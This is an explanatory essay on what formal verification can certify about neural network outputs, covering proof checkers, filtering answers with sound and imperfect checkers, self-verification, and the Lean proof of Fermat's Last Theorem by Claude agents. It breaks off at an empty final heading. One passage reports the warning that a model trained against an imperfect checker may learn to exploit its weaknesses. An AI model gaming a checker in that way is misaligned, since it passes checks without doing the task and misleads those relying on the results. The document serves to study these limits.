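# Turning a neural network's reasoning into verified logic: what formal verification can and cannot certify about learned models

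## The claim and the four things a proof could be about

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove statements about programs, machines or arguments, in a form that a computer can check step by step. Chip designers and mathematicians relied on it long before language models existed. Researchers and companies have begun to pair it with neural networks. The network produces an answer or a proof, and a separate program, called a checker or verifier, accepts or rejects it by fixed rules.

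A language model's output is probabilistic, so the same question can draw different answers, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. A proof checker always gives the same verdict on a given proof. The hope is that if the model generates proofs and the checker tests them, the conclusions of those that pass will be certified. Some people also believe that this makes the model's reasoning trustworthy. One metaphor for this is crystallization, in which fluid guesswork sets into solid logic. Researchers also use "crystallization" for two things that don't involve verification. One is structure that forms inside a network during training, as in the essay *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?*. The other is a drop in the number of dimensions that a model's internal states span while it reasons. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) put this drop at 45% for legal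 questions between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

### Networks, proofs and checkers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, and the weights then stay fixed. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a list of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program draws one token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Only the draw is random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. The network itself is a fixed mathematical function, so it is possible to prove theorems about it.

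A formal language has an exact grammar and exact rules for what follows from what. A proof in such a language is a series of statements, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds in every situation in which its premises hold. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, as in "all whales are fish, all fish have gills, so all whales have gills." A checker can test whether this argument is valid, but someone has to examine a whale to find out that the first premise is false.

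A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) includes a puzzle in which Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. The question is whether Bob or Diana scored higher. A solver can find a ranking that fits all three facts with Bob ahead (Alice, Bob, Diana, Charlie) and another with Diana ahead (Alice, Diana, Charlie, Bob), so neither answer follows from the facts, even if a model gives one confidently.

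Christian Szegedy's *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the strengths and limits of SAT solvers, which handle expressions built from true-or-false variables. They work remarkably well on chip design problems, and mathematicians used them to settle a famous conjecture with a 200-terabyte proof. But they cannot prove that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all integers, because that statement covers infinitely many pairs.

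Proof assistants can handle such statements. A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write proofs in a formal language, usually with automated help, and a small core program, the kernel, does the final check that each proof is valid. Every AI system that has reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs used the proof assistant Lean, according to its chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. The automation around the kernel can be complex and unreliable, because "you only need to trust the small kernel." In one of his examples, a number *n* counts as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*, and a proposed proof that 3 is odd uses *k* = 2. The kernel rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, even though 3 is odd.

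A sound checker never accepts something false relative to the formal statement and its axioms, the basic assumptions of the system. A complete checker accepts or proves everything true within its scope. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that rejects every proof is sound and one that accepts every proof is complete. No program can have both for mathematics as a whole because, as Szegedy explains, essentially every mathematical statement amounts to asking whether some computer program ever stops, and no general procedure answers that question. Designers of proof assistants therefore insist on soundness. A failed search for a proof leaves the statement open, while an accepted proof is a certificate, a record that anyone can recheck without trusting whoever produced it.

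### The argument and its weak step

The hope has no canonical text. Reconstructed as an argument, it runs like this:

1. A language model draws its output from a probability distribution, so any given output may be wrong.
2. A person or a program can translate the model's claim into a formal language and keep its meaning.
3. A sound checker accepts a formal proof only if the conclusion follows from the axioms.
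4. So when a sound checker accepts a proof of the model's claim, the claim is certified, however the model arrived at it.
5. So the model's reasoning is certified.

Step 3 only spells out the definition of soundness. Most of the practical risk is in step 2. The translation it describes is called formalization, or autoformalization when a machine does it, and no kernel can check whether a formal statement means what the original sentence meant. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly et al. had five leading language models translate problems into constraints for a solver. The effect on accuracy ranged from a 34.8% gain on logical tasks to a 44.5% loss on factual ones, and a common measure of uncertainty, the spread of the model's token probabilities, failed to identify the errors. Slides by the head of a mathematics programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, list "Is the formalization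 the same?" first among four open challenges (hosted by the Topos Institute, 2026).

If the translation is accurate, step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, but step 5 still does not follow from step 4. The words "however the model arrived at it" make step 4 a strong claim, because the certificate holds whether the proof came from insight, luck or copying. For the same reason, the certificate guarantees nothing about where the proof came from. A long run of accepted proofs on new and difficult problems is good evidence that a model has real ability, but that evidence is statistical, and the next output could still be wrong.

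The step looks smaller than it is because "reasoning" can mean either the written argument, which a proof assistant checks, or the computation that produced it.

### Szegedy and other advocates

Szegedy makes a similar argument. He co-invented two widely used deep learning techniques, was a founding scientist at xAI, and now works at Math Inc, a company whose software translates written mathematics into Lean. His 2019 paper starts from the thesis that mathematical reasoning "is about reasoning in general" and applies to anything people can specify precisely, from a computer program to a physical model. He considered a system with two parts: a translator that reads mathematics in natural language and generates candidate formal statements, and a theorem prover that tries to prove or refute them. He expected the parts to improve each other, since a better translator would give the prover more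 statements to work on, and a better prover could fill larger gaps in informal arguments. He predicted that this approach would lead machines to surpass people in general reasoning within a decade.

By 2025 he was presenting the same programme as a path to AI safety. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) summarises an interview in which he contrasted the informal reasoning of current language models, prone to "errors and subversion", with provably correct reasoning in formal systems. The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (May 2026) describes his goal as "a machine-checkable layer underneath all reasoning". The fuller summary on Audible adds the goal of AI systems that people can trust "because their reasoning is checkable". Both descriptions are in the hosts' words, and the inference from checkable reasoning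 to a trustworthy system may also be theirs rather than his.

His own paper is more careful. It limits the thesis to reasoning from "fully formalized premises and the general rules of logic", which excludes most of what people ask of a language model. It also warns that the plan could fail through mistranslation: if the filter on candidate statements is too weak, the system trains on its own bad translations and produces worse ones. Mistranslation is likely because mathematical texts rely on assumptions stated in other textbooks and use one term in subtly different senses. In practice, the programme has done well. Scientific American reports that Math Inc gave its system Gauss only a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and that Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean code, which later passed verification.

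Step 5 appears more openly at Harmonic, whose system Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with proofs in Lean. The show notes for *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence* (2026), an episode of Summation with Auren Hoffman, credit Aristotle with "shifting from probabilistic guesses to formal logic". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, the interviewer asked whether Harmonic had done any interpretability work, the study of what goes on inside models. Achim, a co-founder, answered that people often treat interpretability as a proxy for trustworthiness, and that Harmonic had "solved the trustworthiness question upfront by focusing on formally verified output". He said that how the model does mathematics was something to look into later.

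Achim has a strong case when the customer wants a theorem. His co-founder Vlad Tenev points out that nobody will read a 5,000-page proof, but Lean can check one. However, Achim had just said that interpretability is meant to ensure that a system does the right thing and matches the user's intent, and a correct theorem does not show that the system will do so in anything else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defends interpretability for this reason, arguing that seeing a model's mechanisms lets people check whether it is aligned with human values. Aristotle also still relies on guessing. Achim says in the same interview that it makes many mistakes and explores many failed paths on the way to a proof, and Lean rejects the failures.

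*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) takes the same step in a technical setting. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, and it is faithful if its stated steps are the ones that produced the answer. Perrier prompted GPT-5 to solve school word problems by writing small programs in which each step names an operation and quantities can carry units, so that adding dollars to a plain count breaks the rules. Software then counted how many steps obeyed the rules and checked whether a chain of those steps led from the numbers in the problem to the answer. The paper calls the successful conversion of a chain of thought into such a program a "strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness".

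In tests on 199 problems, runs that passed the looser of two gates gave the right answer 87.2% of the time, against 40.9% for runs that failed it. For the stricter gate, the figures were 91.6% and 42.4%. The gates work as filters, but passing one does not certify that an answer is correct, since about one accepted run in eight was wrong under the looser gate and one in twelve under the stricter. The looser gate accepts a run when as few as 30% of its steps meet their preconditions, and even a program with no violations can add two prices where the problem called for subtracting them. The procedure also never examines the computation inside GPT-5, so it cannot show that the written steps produced the answer, which is what faithfulness requires.

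### Four objects of proof

Advocates and critics of the argument often have different proofs in mind, so it helps to sort proofs by what they are about. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) does this for fact-checking, sorting 121 works by what each one formalises: the claim, the reasoning, the system that does the checking, the environment in which claims spread, or the legal obligations on the system. Work on the claim and the reasoning is mature. Most of the tools relevant to the checking system exist in other fields but are hardly used in fact-checking.

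For a learned model, four objects matter:

- An answer is a single output, such as a number or a theorem. A proof about it establishes that this output is correct.
- A written argument is the series of steps that the model sets down. A proof about it establishes that each step follows from what came before.
- Input-output behaviour is the way outputs depend on inputs. A proof about it establishes a network property, a statement about a trained network's outputs for every input in a defined set.
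- The learned algorithm is the procedure that the weights carry out between input and output. A proof about it establishes that the network works by that procedure.

Each proof needs its own specification, the formal statement of what is to be proved. A small example shows how much the four specifications differ. A model is trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and to show its working. Given 37 + 48, it writes that 7 plus 8 is 15, that it puts down 5 and carries 1, that 3 plus 4 plus 1 is 8, and that the answer is 85.

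A proof that 37 + 48 = 85 certifies the answer, but the working could still be wrong. If the model had written 7 + 8 = 25 and then carried 1 instead of 2, the two errors would have cancelled, and the same proof would have certified its answer of 85.

A checker that goes through the working line by line would catch those slips. When it accepts the correct version, it certifies only the argument for 37 + 48. Given 52 + 19, the same model might omit the carry and print 61.

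To cover all the sums, let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the model's numerical answer for *a* and *b*, with the program always taking the most probable token so that the answer isn't random. The specification is now that *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b* for every *a* and *b* from 0 to 99. That makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, few enough to prove the property by running the model on each of them. The result is far stronger than a proof about one answer, and it includes 37 + 48. It doesn't cover 100 + 1, even if the model accepts longer numbers. It also doesn't show how the network adds, because a network that memorised the 10,000 sums and one that carries digits could give identical answers on these pairs.

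A proof about the algorithm would distinguish those two networks. It needs a description of the carrying procedure and a demonstration that the weights implement it on every input in some stated range. The demonstration is the hard part, because nothing in a file of weights marks which numbers handle the carry. Proving that the procedure itself adds correctly for numbers of any length is routine in a proof assistant. Together, the two results imply that the network behaves correctly across the stated range, and therefore that each single answer within it is correct. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes exporting what a network has learned as verified code and running that code in place of the network.

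The implications run only from the algorithm to the behaviour to the answer, and the written argument is not part of that sequence. A network that carries digits internally and one that looks up a memorised 85 could write identical working for 37 + 48, and a line-by-line check would have to accept both.

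## How an external checker filters a model's answers

The simplest way to use a checker is to test each answer separately and show the user only those that pass. This is different from lowering a language model's temperature setting, although the crystallization metaphor suggests cooling.

### Cooling and conditioning

A language model computes a score, *z*ᵢ, for each possible next token, and the sampling program converts the scores into probabilities:

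*p*ᵢ ∝ exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model scores the wrong one at 2 and the right one at 1. The right answer has a probability of 26.9% at *T* = 1, 11.9% at *T* = 0.5, and about 1 in 22,000 at *T* = 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the output more consistent, but in this case it also makes the wrong answer more likely. Raising it helps little, because the probability of the right answer only rises towards 50%.

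Filtering multiplies the model's probability for each answer by 1 if the checker accepts it and by 0 if the checker rejects it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Statisticians call this conditioning on acceptance. A sound checker rejects every wrong answer, so wrong answers end up with probability 0 however highly the model scored them. In the example, the right answer's probability rises from 26.9% to 100%.

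The usual method is to draw answers until one passes the checker, which takes on average 1 divided by the probability of passing. When the model prefers a wrong answer, lowering the temperature *T* increases the number of draws needed. If the checker accepts every right answer, the average is 3.7 draws at *T* = 1, 8.4 at *T* = 0.5 and about 22,000 at *T* = 0.1.

When outputs are long, checking only finished ones can take an enormous number of attempts. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, consider a model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, where any string containing a c is unacceptable. Only about one in 3,300 of its 20-letter strings passes. Checking each letter as it is written, and redrawing any c, produces an acceptable string in about 30 letter draws. But unfinished answers are harder to judge than finished ones, so developers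 usually train a second model to estimate how promising an unfinished answer is, and small errors in the estimates accumulate. If the estimates slightly overrate strings that end in a, the finished strings still contain no c, but they contain too many a's, and the distortion grows with the square root of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the problem with an algorithm that sometimes deletes letters and tries again.

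### When the checker makes mistakes

Most checkers in everyday use are not sound. Unit tests, for example, run a program on sample inputs and miss any bug that those inputs don't trigger. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the checker accepts 540 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 98.5% of accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, where the model is right 1% of the time, the same checker accepts 9 right answers and about 20 wrong ones, so only 31% of accepted answers are right.

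It is tempting to respond by sampling more. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that a system submits a right answer after *N* independent draws, if it picks at random among the accepted ones:

*S*(*N*) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *a* is the chance that a single draw is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong. More draws bring the second factor closer to 1 but do not change *a*/*s*. In the hard case, *a*/*s* is 31%. The table applies the formula to that case and to a sound checker that also accepts 90% of right answers.

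| Draws | Imperfect checker: right | Imperfect checker: wrong | Imperfect checker: no answer | Sound checker: right | Sound checker: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 8% | 17% | 75% | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 60% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 69% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |

With the imperfect checker, sampling until an answer passes mostly replaces "no answer" with a wrong answer. With the sound checker, any answer that passes is right, but a user limited to 100 draws gets no answer 40% of the time.

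Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted attempts, no amount of resampling lets the weak model catch up. They found such cases on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they filtered programs with the original tests and then used a much larger hidden set of tests to grade those that passed. When they penalized each wrong program that passed the original tests, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free, and it was zero for some weak models. Extra attempts did harm because the problems still unsolved after several tries tend to be the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern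 in mathematics. Automatic grading gave higher accuracy than manual grading however many samples the models drew, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

Tests also miss a larger share of better models' mistakes. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small older model, passed HumanEval's original tests, against 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have more errors among their accepted programs. These findings can both be true because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose that one model is right 90% of the time, that 31% of its wrong programs pass, and that every right program passes. Then 3.3% of its accepted programs are wrong. For a model that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong programs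 passing, the figure is 11.9%.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language models acting as judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine randomly chosen verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Overall success barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majority voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 samples per question, using nine verdicts improved success by 4.8 percentage points.

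### A solver as fallback

One way to avoid abstentions is to keep a solver in reserve. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, call this Verification-Interposed Execution. For an input *x*, the system outputs

- *f*(*x*), the network's answer, if it passes the check
- *g*(*x*), the answer of a sound solver, otherwise.

Their main example is Sudoku, where checking a completed grid is easy but finding one can take a long search. AKOrN, which they describe as the leading purely neural solver, is right on 89.5% of puzzles from a harder set than it was built for, with 17 to 34 starting digits instead of 31 to 42. In the combined system, the solver answers the other 10.5%, and every grid that reaches the user is correct. This guarantee doesn't depend on the network. An older network, SATNet, falls from 98.3% to 3.2% when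 given the same harder puzzles. If it replaced AKOrN, the solver would answer nearly all the puzzles, and every grid that reached the user would still be correct.

In this example, a solver alone would be more than 200 times faster than the network. Kong and colleagues estimate about 10 milliseconds for one neural answer, while the solver Tdoku needs about 42 microseconds for even the hardest puzzles. AKOrN also took 4,096 samples per puzzle to reach 89.5%. A network is more useful when the solver's search is slow, or when the solver can't read the input, such as a photograph of the puzzle. With a photograph, the solver guarantees a correct solution only for the digits the network read, which may differ from those in the photograph.

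Kong and colleagues limit their proposal to problems where people can state the constraints exactly, checking takes little computation and violations have serious consequences. The full guarantee also needs a solver that always finishes, which exists for Sudoku but not for mathematics as a whole. They also cite code generation as a success for the same approach, because feedback from tests raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80% to 91%. But GPT-4 wrote those tests, and a wrong program can pass them, so the Sudoku guarantee doesn't apply to code generation.

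Even a sound check covers only what the checker examines. In *ProofSketch*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2025) asked small language models whether statements were true, false or unknown, given some facts and rules. The models gave an answer with a few supporting claims, and a program checked the claims against everything that follows from the facts and rules. With Mistral-7B, 84% of responses received a certificate but only 52% of the answers were right, so at least 32% of responses had both a certificate and a wrong answer. This is possible because a claim can be true without supporting the answer given with it.

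### Can a model check itself?

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a model needs an external checker because it can't reliably judge its own answers. They believe that language models retrieve approximate matches from their training data. If so, the difficulty of a task makes no difference, and a model doesn't benefit when checking a solution is easier than finding one, as it is for many algorithms. Optimism about self-checking rests largely on that benefit. Kong and colleagues summarise the argument as "self-verification is circular", meaning that the model judges an answer with the same learned patterns that produced it.

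In one early experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at finding them. Asking it to criticise and revise its own work lowered its score, because it failed to recognise correct colourings it had already found and went on to submit wrong ones. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reported similar failures on three reasoning and planning tasks. A much simpler method, in which the model made many guesses without feedback and a sound checker picked out a correct one, worked well.

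Kambhampati and colleagues propose a loop in which the model suggests plans and external critics test them. The critics make the system sound, but it finds a plan only if the model suggests one that passes their tests.

Newer results show that models can check their own work to some extent, contrary to earlier claims. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to verify their own answers made even small ones much more accurate at judging their own and other models' solutions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking helped some models separate their right answers from their wrong ones, but the results varied between models and sometimes between prompts. Much of the advantage also disappeared when self-checking was compared with stronger confidence measures that need no second pass.

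The circularity argument still holds for guarantees. A self-check is an imperfect checker, so the calculations above apply to it. It is also likely to err where the model does, because a misconception that leads to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right.

### Checkers that learn

No formal checker exists for most questions, so developers train a checker instead. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained checkers contributed to gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it develops a theory of how well they can work. The checker reads an argument step by step. It makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a right one. Soundness mistakes are usually worse because later steps build on the error, whereas the model can try again after a wrong rejection.

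In the theory, a learner starts with a finite list of candidate checkers, one of which is perfect. After judging each argument, it learns where the first wrong step was, if there was one. If it follows the majority of the candidates that have been right so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 candidates it makes at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject whenever any remaining candidate rejects, and each of its mistakes may eliminate only one candidate. In the worst case, it wrongly rejects 1,023 good arguments before it finds the perfect checker.

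Allowing a single soundness mistake can remove almost all of that burden. In the worst case that Balcan and colleagues construct, each candidate checker rejects exactly one argument. A learner can accept every argument until it wrongly accepts one, and that mistake identifies the perfect checker.

A learned checker can improve a weak model. Suppose that, after any correct beginning, the model has at least a 50% chance of writing a correct next step. A 20-step argument might then be fully correct only once in about a million attempts. If a reliable checker tests each step and the model redraws the rejected ones, the whole argument takes about 40 draws. The combined system returns either an argument or "I don't know". The upper limit on the probability of a wrong argument depends on the checker's soundness mistakes during training, while completeness mistakes mainly cause more abstentions.

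These results need strong assumptions. The perfect checker must be on the list, an expert must label the training arguments, and new problems must statistically resemble the training problems. Every correct beginning must also have a correct continuation that the model can find. Unless the learned checker is perfectly sound, the limit on wrong arguments is an average over problems, so it doesn't certify any particular argument.

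The training method also matters, because a checker that learns only from records of an expert at work is never exposed to the consequences of its own mistakes. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which one wrong rejection leads the model to propose a bad step that rarely appears in the expert's records, and the checker may then accept it.

### A theorem about convergence

Even with a sound checker, the model might never produce a right answer. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that appears to rule this out. They model the production of verified software in four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats) and passing a solver's final check. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability, δ, and the system retries each stage until it succeeds. If δ is above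 zero, the system reaches the verified state with probability 1. Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or 8 attempts when δ = 0.5.

The average follows from the assumptions, but the assumption that δ is above zero can fail. If the code has a bug that violates the specification, no valid proof exists, and a sound checker has to reject every attempt. The chance of passing the last stage is then zero, and in this mathematical model the system never goes back to repair the code. A contradictory specification has the same effect. A true goal can also go unproved because the model never writes the invariant that the proof needs or because the solver can't handle the problem. Engineers often can't know in advance whether a proof exists, or therefore whether the theorem applies to their problem.

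The assumption that δ stays constant matters too. Suppose the first attempt at a stage has a 1/4 chance of success, the second 1/9, the third 1/16 and so on. Half of all runs would then never complete the stage, even though every attempt has some chance of success. Real systems might behave like this if a model keeps repeating the same failed idea.

Dantas and colleagues cite published success rates between 36% and 88% as typical values of δ, but a success rate across many problems is different from the chance of success on one problem. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

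Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials confirmed the theorem and that every run reached verification. The trials were random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, and generating them took about a tenth of a second of computing time. The trials used no language model or verifier, and Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

The simulations do show an error in another part of the theorem, an upper limit on the chance of a long run. Dantas and colleagues recommend using this limit to set timeouts. For δ = 0.5, their formula gives a less than 1% chance of needing more than 10 attempts. The correct value under their assumptions is 17%, and in their simulations the slowest 1% of runs took about 17 attempts or more.

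### The model behind the filter

Filtering changes which answers reach the user but not the model's weights. In the system that Kong and colleagues propose, the checker's feedback goes into the network's next input and never changes its weights. In the two-answer example at *T* = 1, a sound checker lets through only right answers, but without the checker the model is again wrong 73.1% of the time. Anything the model writes outside the checker's scope is also unfiltered. A system that submits only verified proofs can still describe a proof wrongly in its covering note, or give bad advice about which theorem to use.

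Developers can train the model on accepted answers, which changes its weights. Kambhampati and colleagues expect plans that have passed sound critics to make better training data. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect checker may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses instead of solving the task. Even a sound checker certifies only the answers it has checked, so the retrained model's new answers still need checking.

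## What a machine-checked proof establishes

The guarantees in the previous section depend on a sound checker. Proof assistants come closest to providing one in mathematics and software, where people can state a claim exactly.

### How a kernel checks a proof

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined formal proof using only one rule for adding a line. As Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a new line can be *B* if *A* and "*A* implies *B*" both appear earlier in the proof. Suppose the axioms include *P* and "*P* implies *Q*". Then the list "*P*; *P* implies *Q*; *Q*" is a proof of *Q*. To check the last line, a program only has to find the other two above it. This check doesn't depend on what *P* and *Q* mean, and it requires none of the ingenuity needed to find the proof.

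Lean applies the same idea in a different format. Every expression in Lean has a type, just as 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "*P* implies *Q*" is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*, so applying it to a proof of *P* gives an expression of type *Q*. The kernel computes the type of the whole expression from its parts and compares the result with the statement. If someone supplies a proof of *R* where the function needs a proof of *P*, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel also has to recognise when two differently written types are the same, such as a statement about 2 + 2 and the same statement about 4. This takes computation, which is one reason even a small kernel is a complicated program.

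People have checked some very hard theorems this way. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, and Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel's verdict depends only on the statement and the proof, not on who wrote the proof. A weaker author gets fewer proofs past a sound kernel, but each accepted proof is as trustworthy as an expert's. With the imperfect checker in the previous section, accepted answers became less trustworthy as the model got worse.

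### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest Lean proof so far shows how unreliable the source of a proof can be when a kernel checks it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year and Richard Taylor's help to close it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. The proof is about 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. People wrote none of the Lean code or the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

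The agents made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document with excerpts from their reasoning, quotes one agent that had approved a false statement because it cancelled a function on the wrong side of an equation. When another agent objected, the first wrote "I MISSED this" and set out to post a correction. Agents also caught several false statements before anyone tried to prove them. Earlier attempts at the whole project had failed because the agents lost track of its state. These mistakes don't weaken the final proof, because the kernel had to accept all 29,511 theorems in it.

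The first announcement of success was premature. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that checked each theorem separately while assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. Such a system could in principle accept circular reasoning, such as two theorems that each relied on the other. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on the night of 17 August, an agent told the project's readers that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled every theorem from its source code, and a day later it built the whole proof as a single project. The team set the build to fail if the theorem depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Two outside tools then confirmed that the proof was of the intended statement and that a second, independently written kernel accepted it.

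The machine-checked proof establishes Fermat's Last Theorem, but it contains theorems by Ribet, Mazur and others only in the cases needed for that result. According to its documentation, these versions should not be cited as the general theorems. The restrictions can't weaken the conclusion, because the final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. That statement is one line long, so a reader can see what was proved without reading the rest of the 13 million lines.

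Checking the proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Anthropic released the code without comments, and about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. An upgrade to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the files.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Kevin Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to write a readable Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he examined Claude's version. In November 2026 he published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena, as a guide to the questions people should ask when they hear that a theorem must be right because Lean has checked it. They should begin by asking whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

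∀ *a b c n* : ℕ, *n* ≥ 3 → *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

In words, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3 then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ differs from *c*ⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is grammatical, but any attempt to prove it would fail.

Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to write the proof. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone corrects the formula by requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive, but also requires *c* to be smaller than *a*. Then *c*ⁿ is smaller than *a*ⁿ and can't equal *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ. The proof takes a few lines and the kernel accepts it, but it doesn't establish the theorem that took mathematicians 350 years to prove.

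A mismatch can also be obvious. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem in around 38 of the 290 cases where a theorem came with Lean code. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It described the files as Lean code that goes with the papers, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. He has no reason to think that the other files would fail his tests, but nobody had yet run the tests on many of them. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code.

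Reading the statement is harder when its concepts aren't yet in a trusted library. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which fall into several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Stating the theorem takes a few lines of Lean, but those lines rely on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. An error in those definitions would change what the theorem means. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines.

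Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument has some force because if the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and no valid proof would exist. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition so loose that it covers groups it shouldn't, since that would make the statement easier to prove and the kernel would accept the proof. Only someone who reads the definitions, or proves further theorems about them, would notice the error.

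A Lean proof doesn't certify the paper that comes with it, even when it proves the intended statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to its written proof. If they are right, Lean has still certified the formal theorem, but the written proof needs its own check.

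Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. Anyone can check this on a laptop if the proof is short. When Anthropic asked him to look at the Fermat proof, his computer quickly ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until he could compile it. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. He had opened the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and could in theory delete files.

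### When a kernel accepts a false proof

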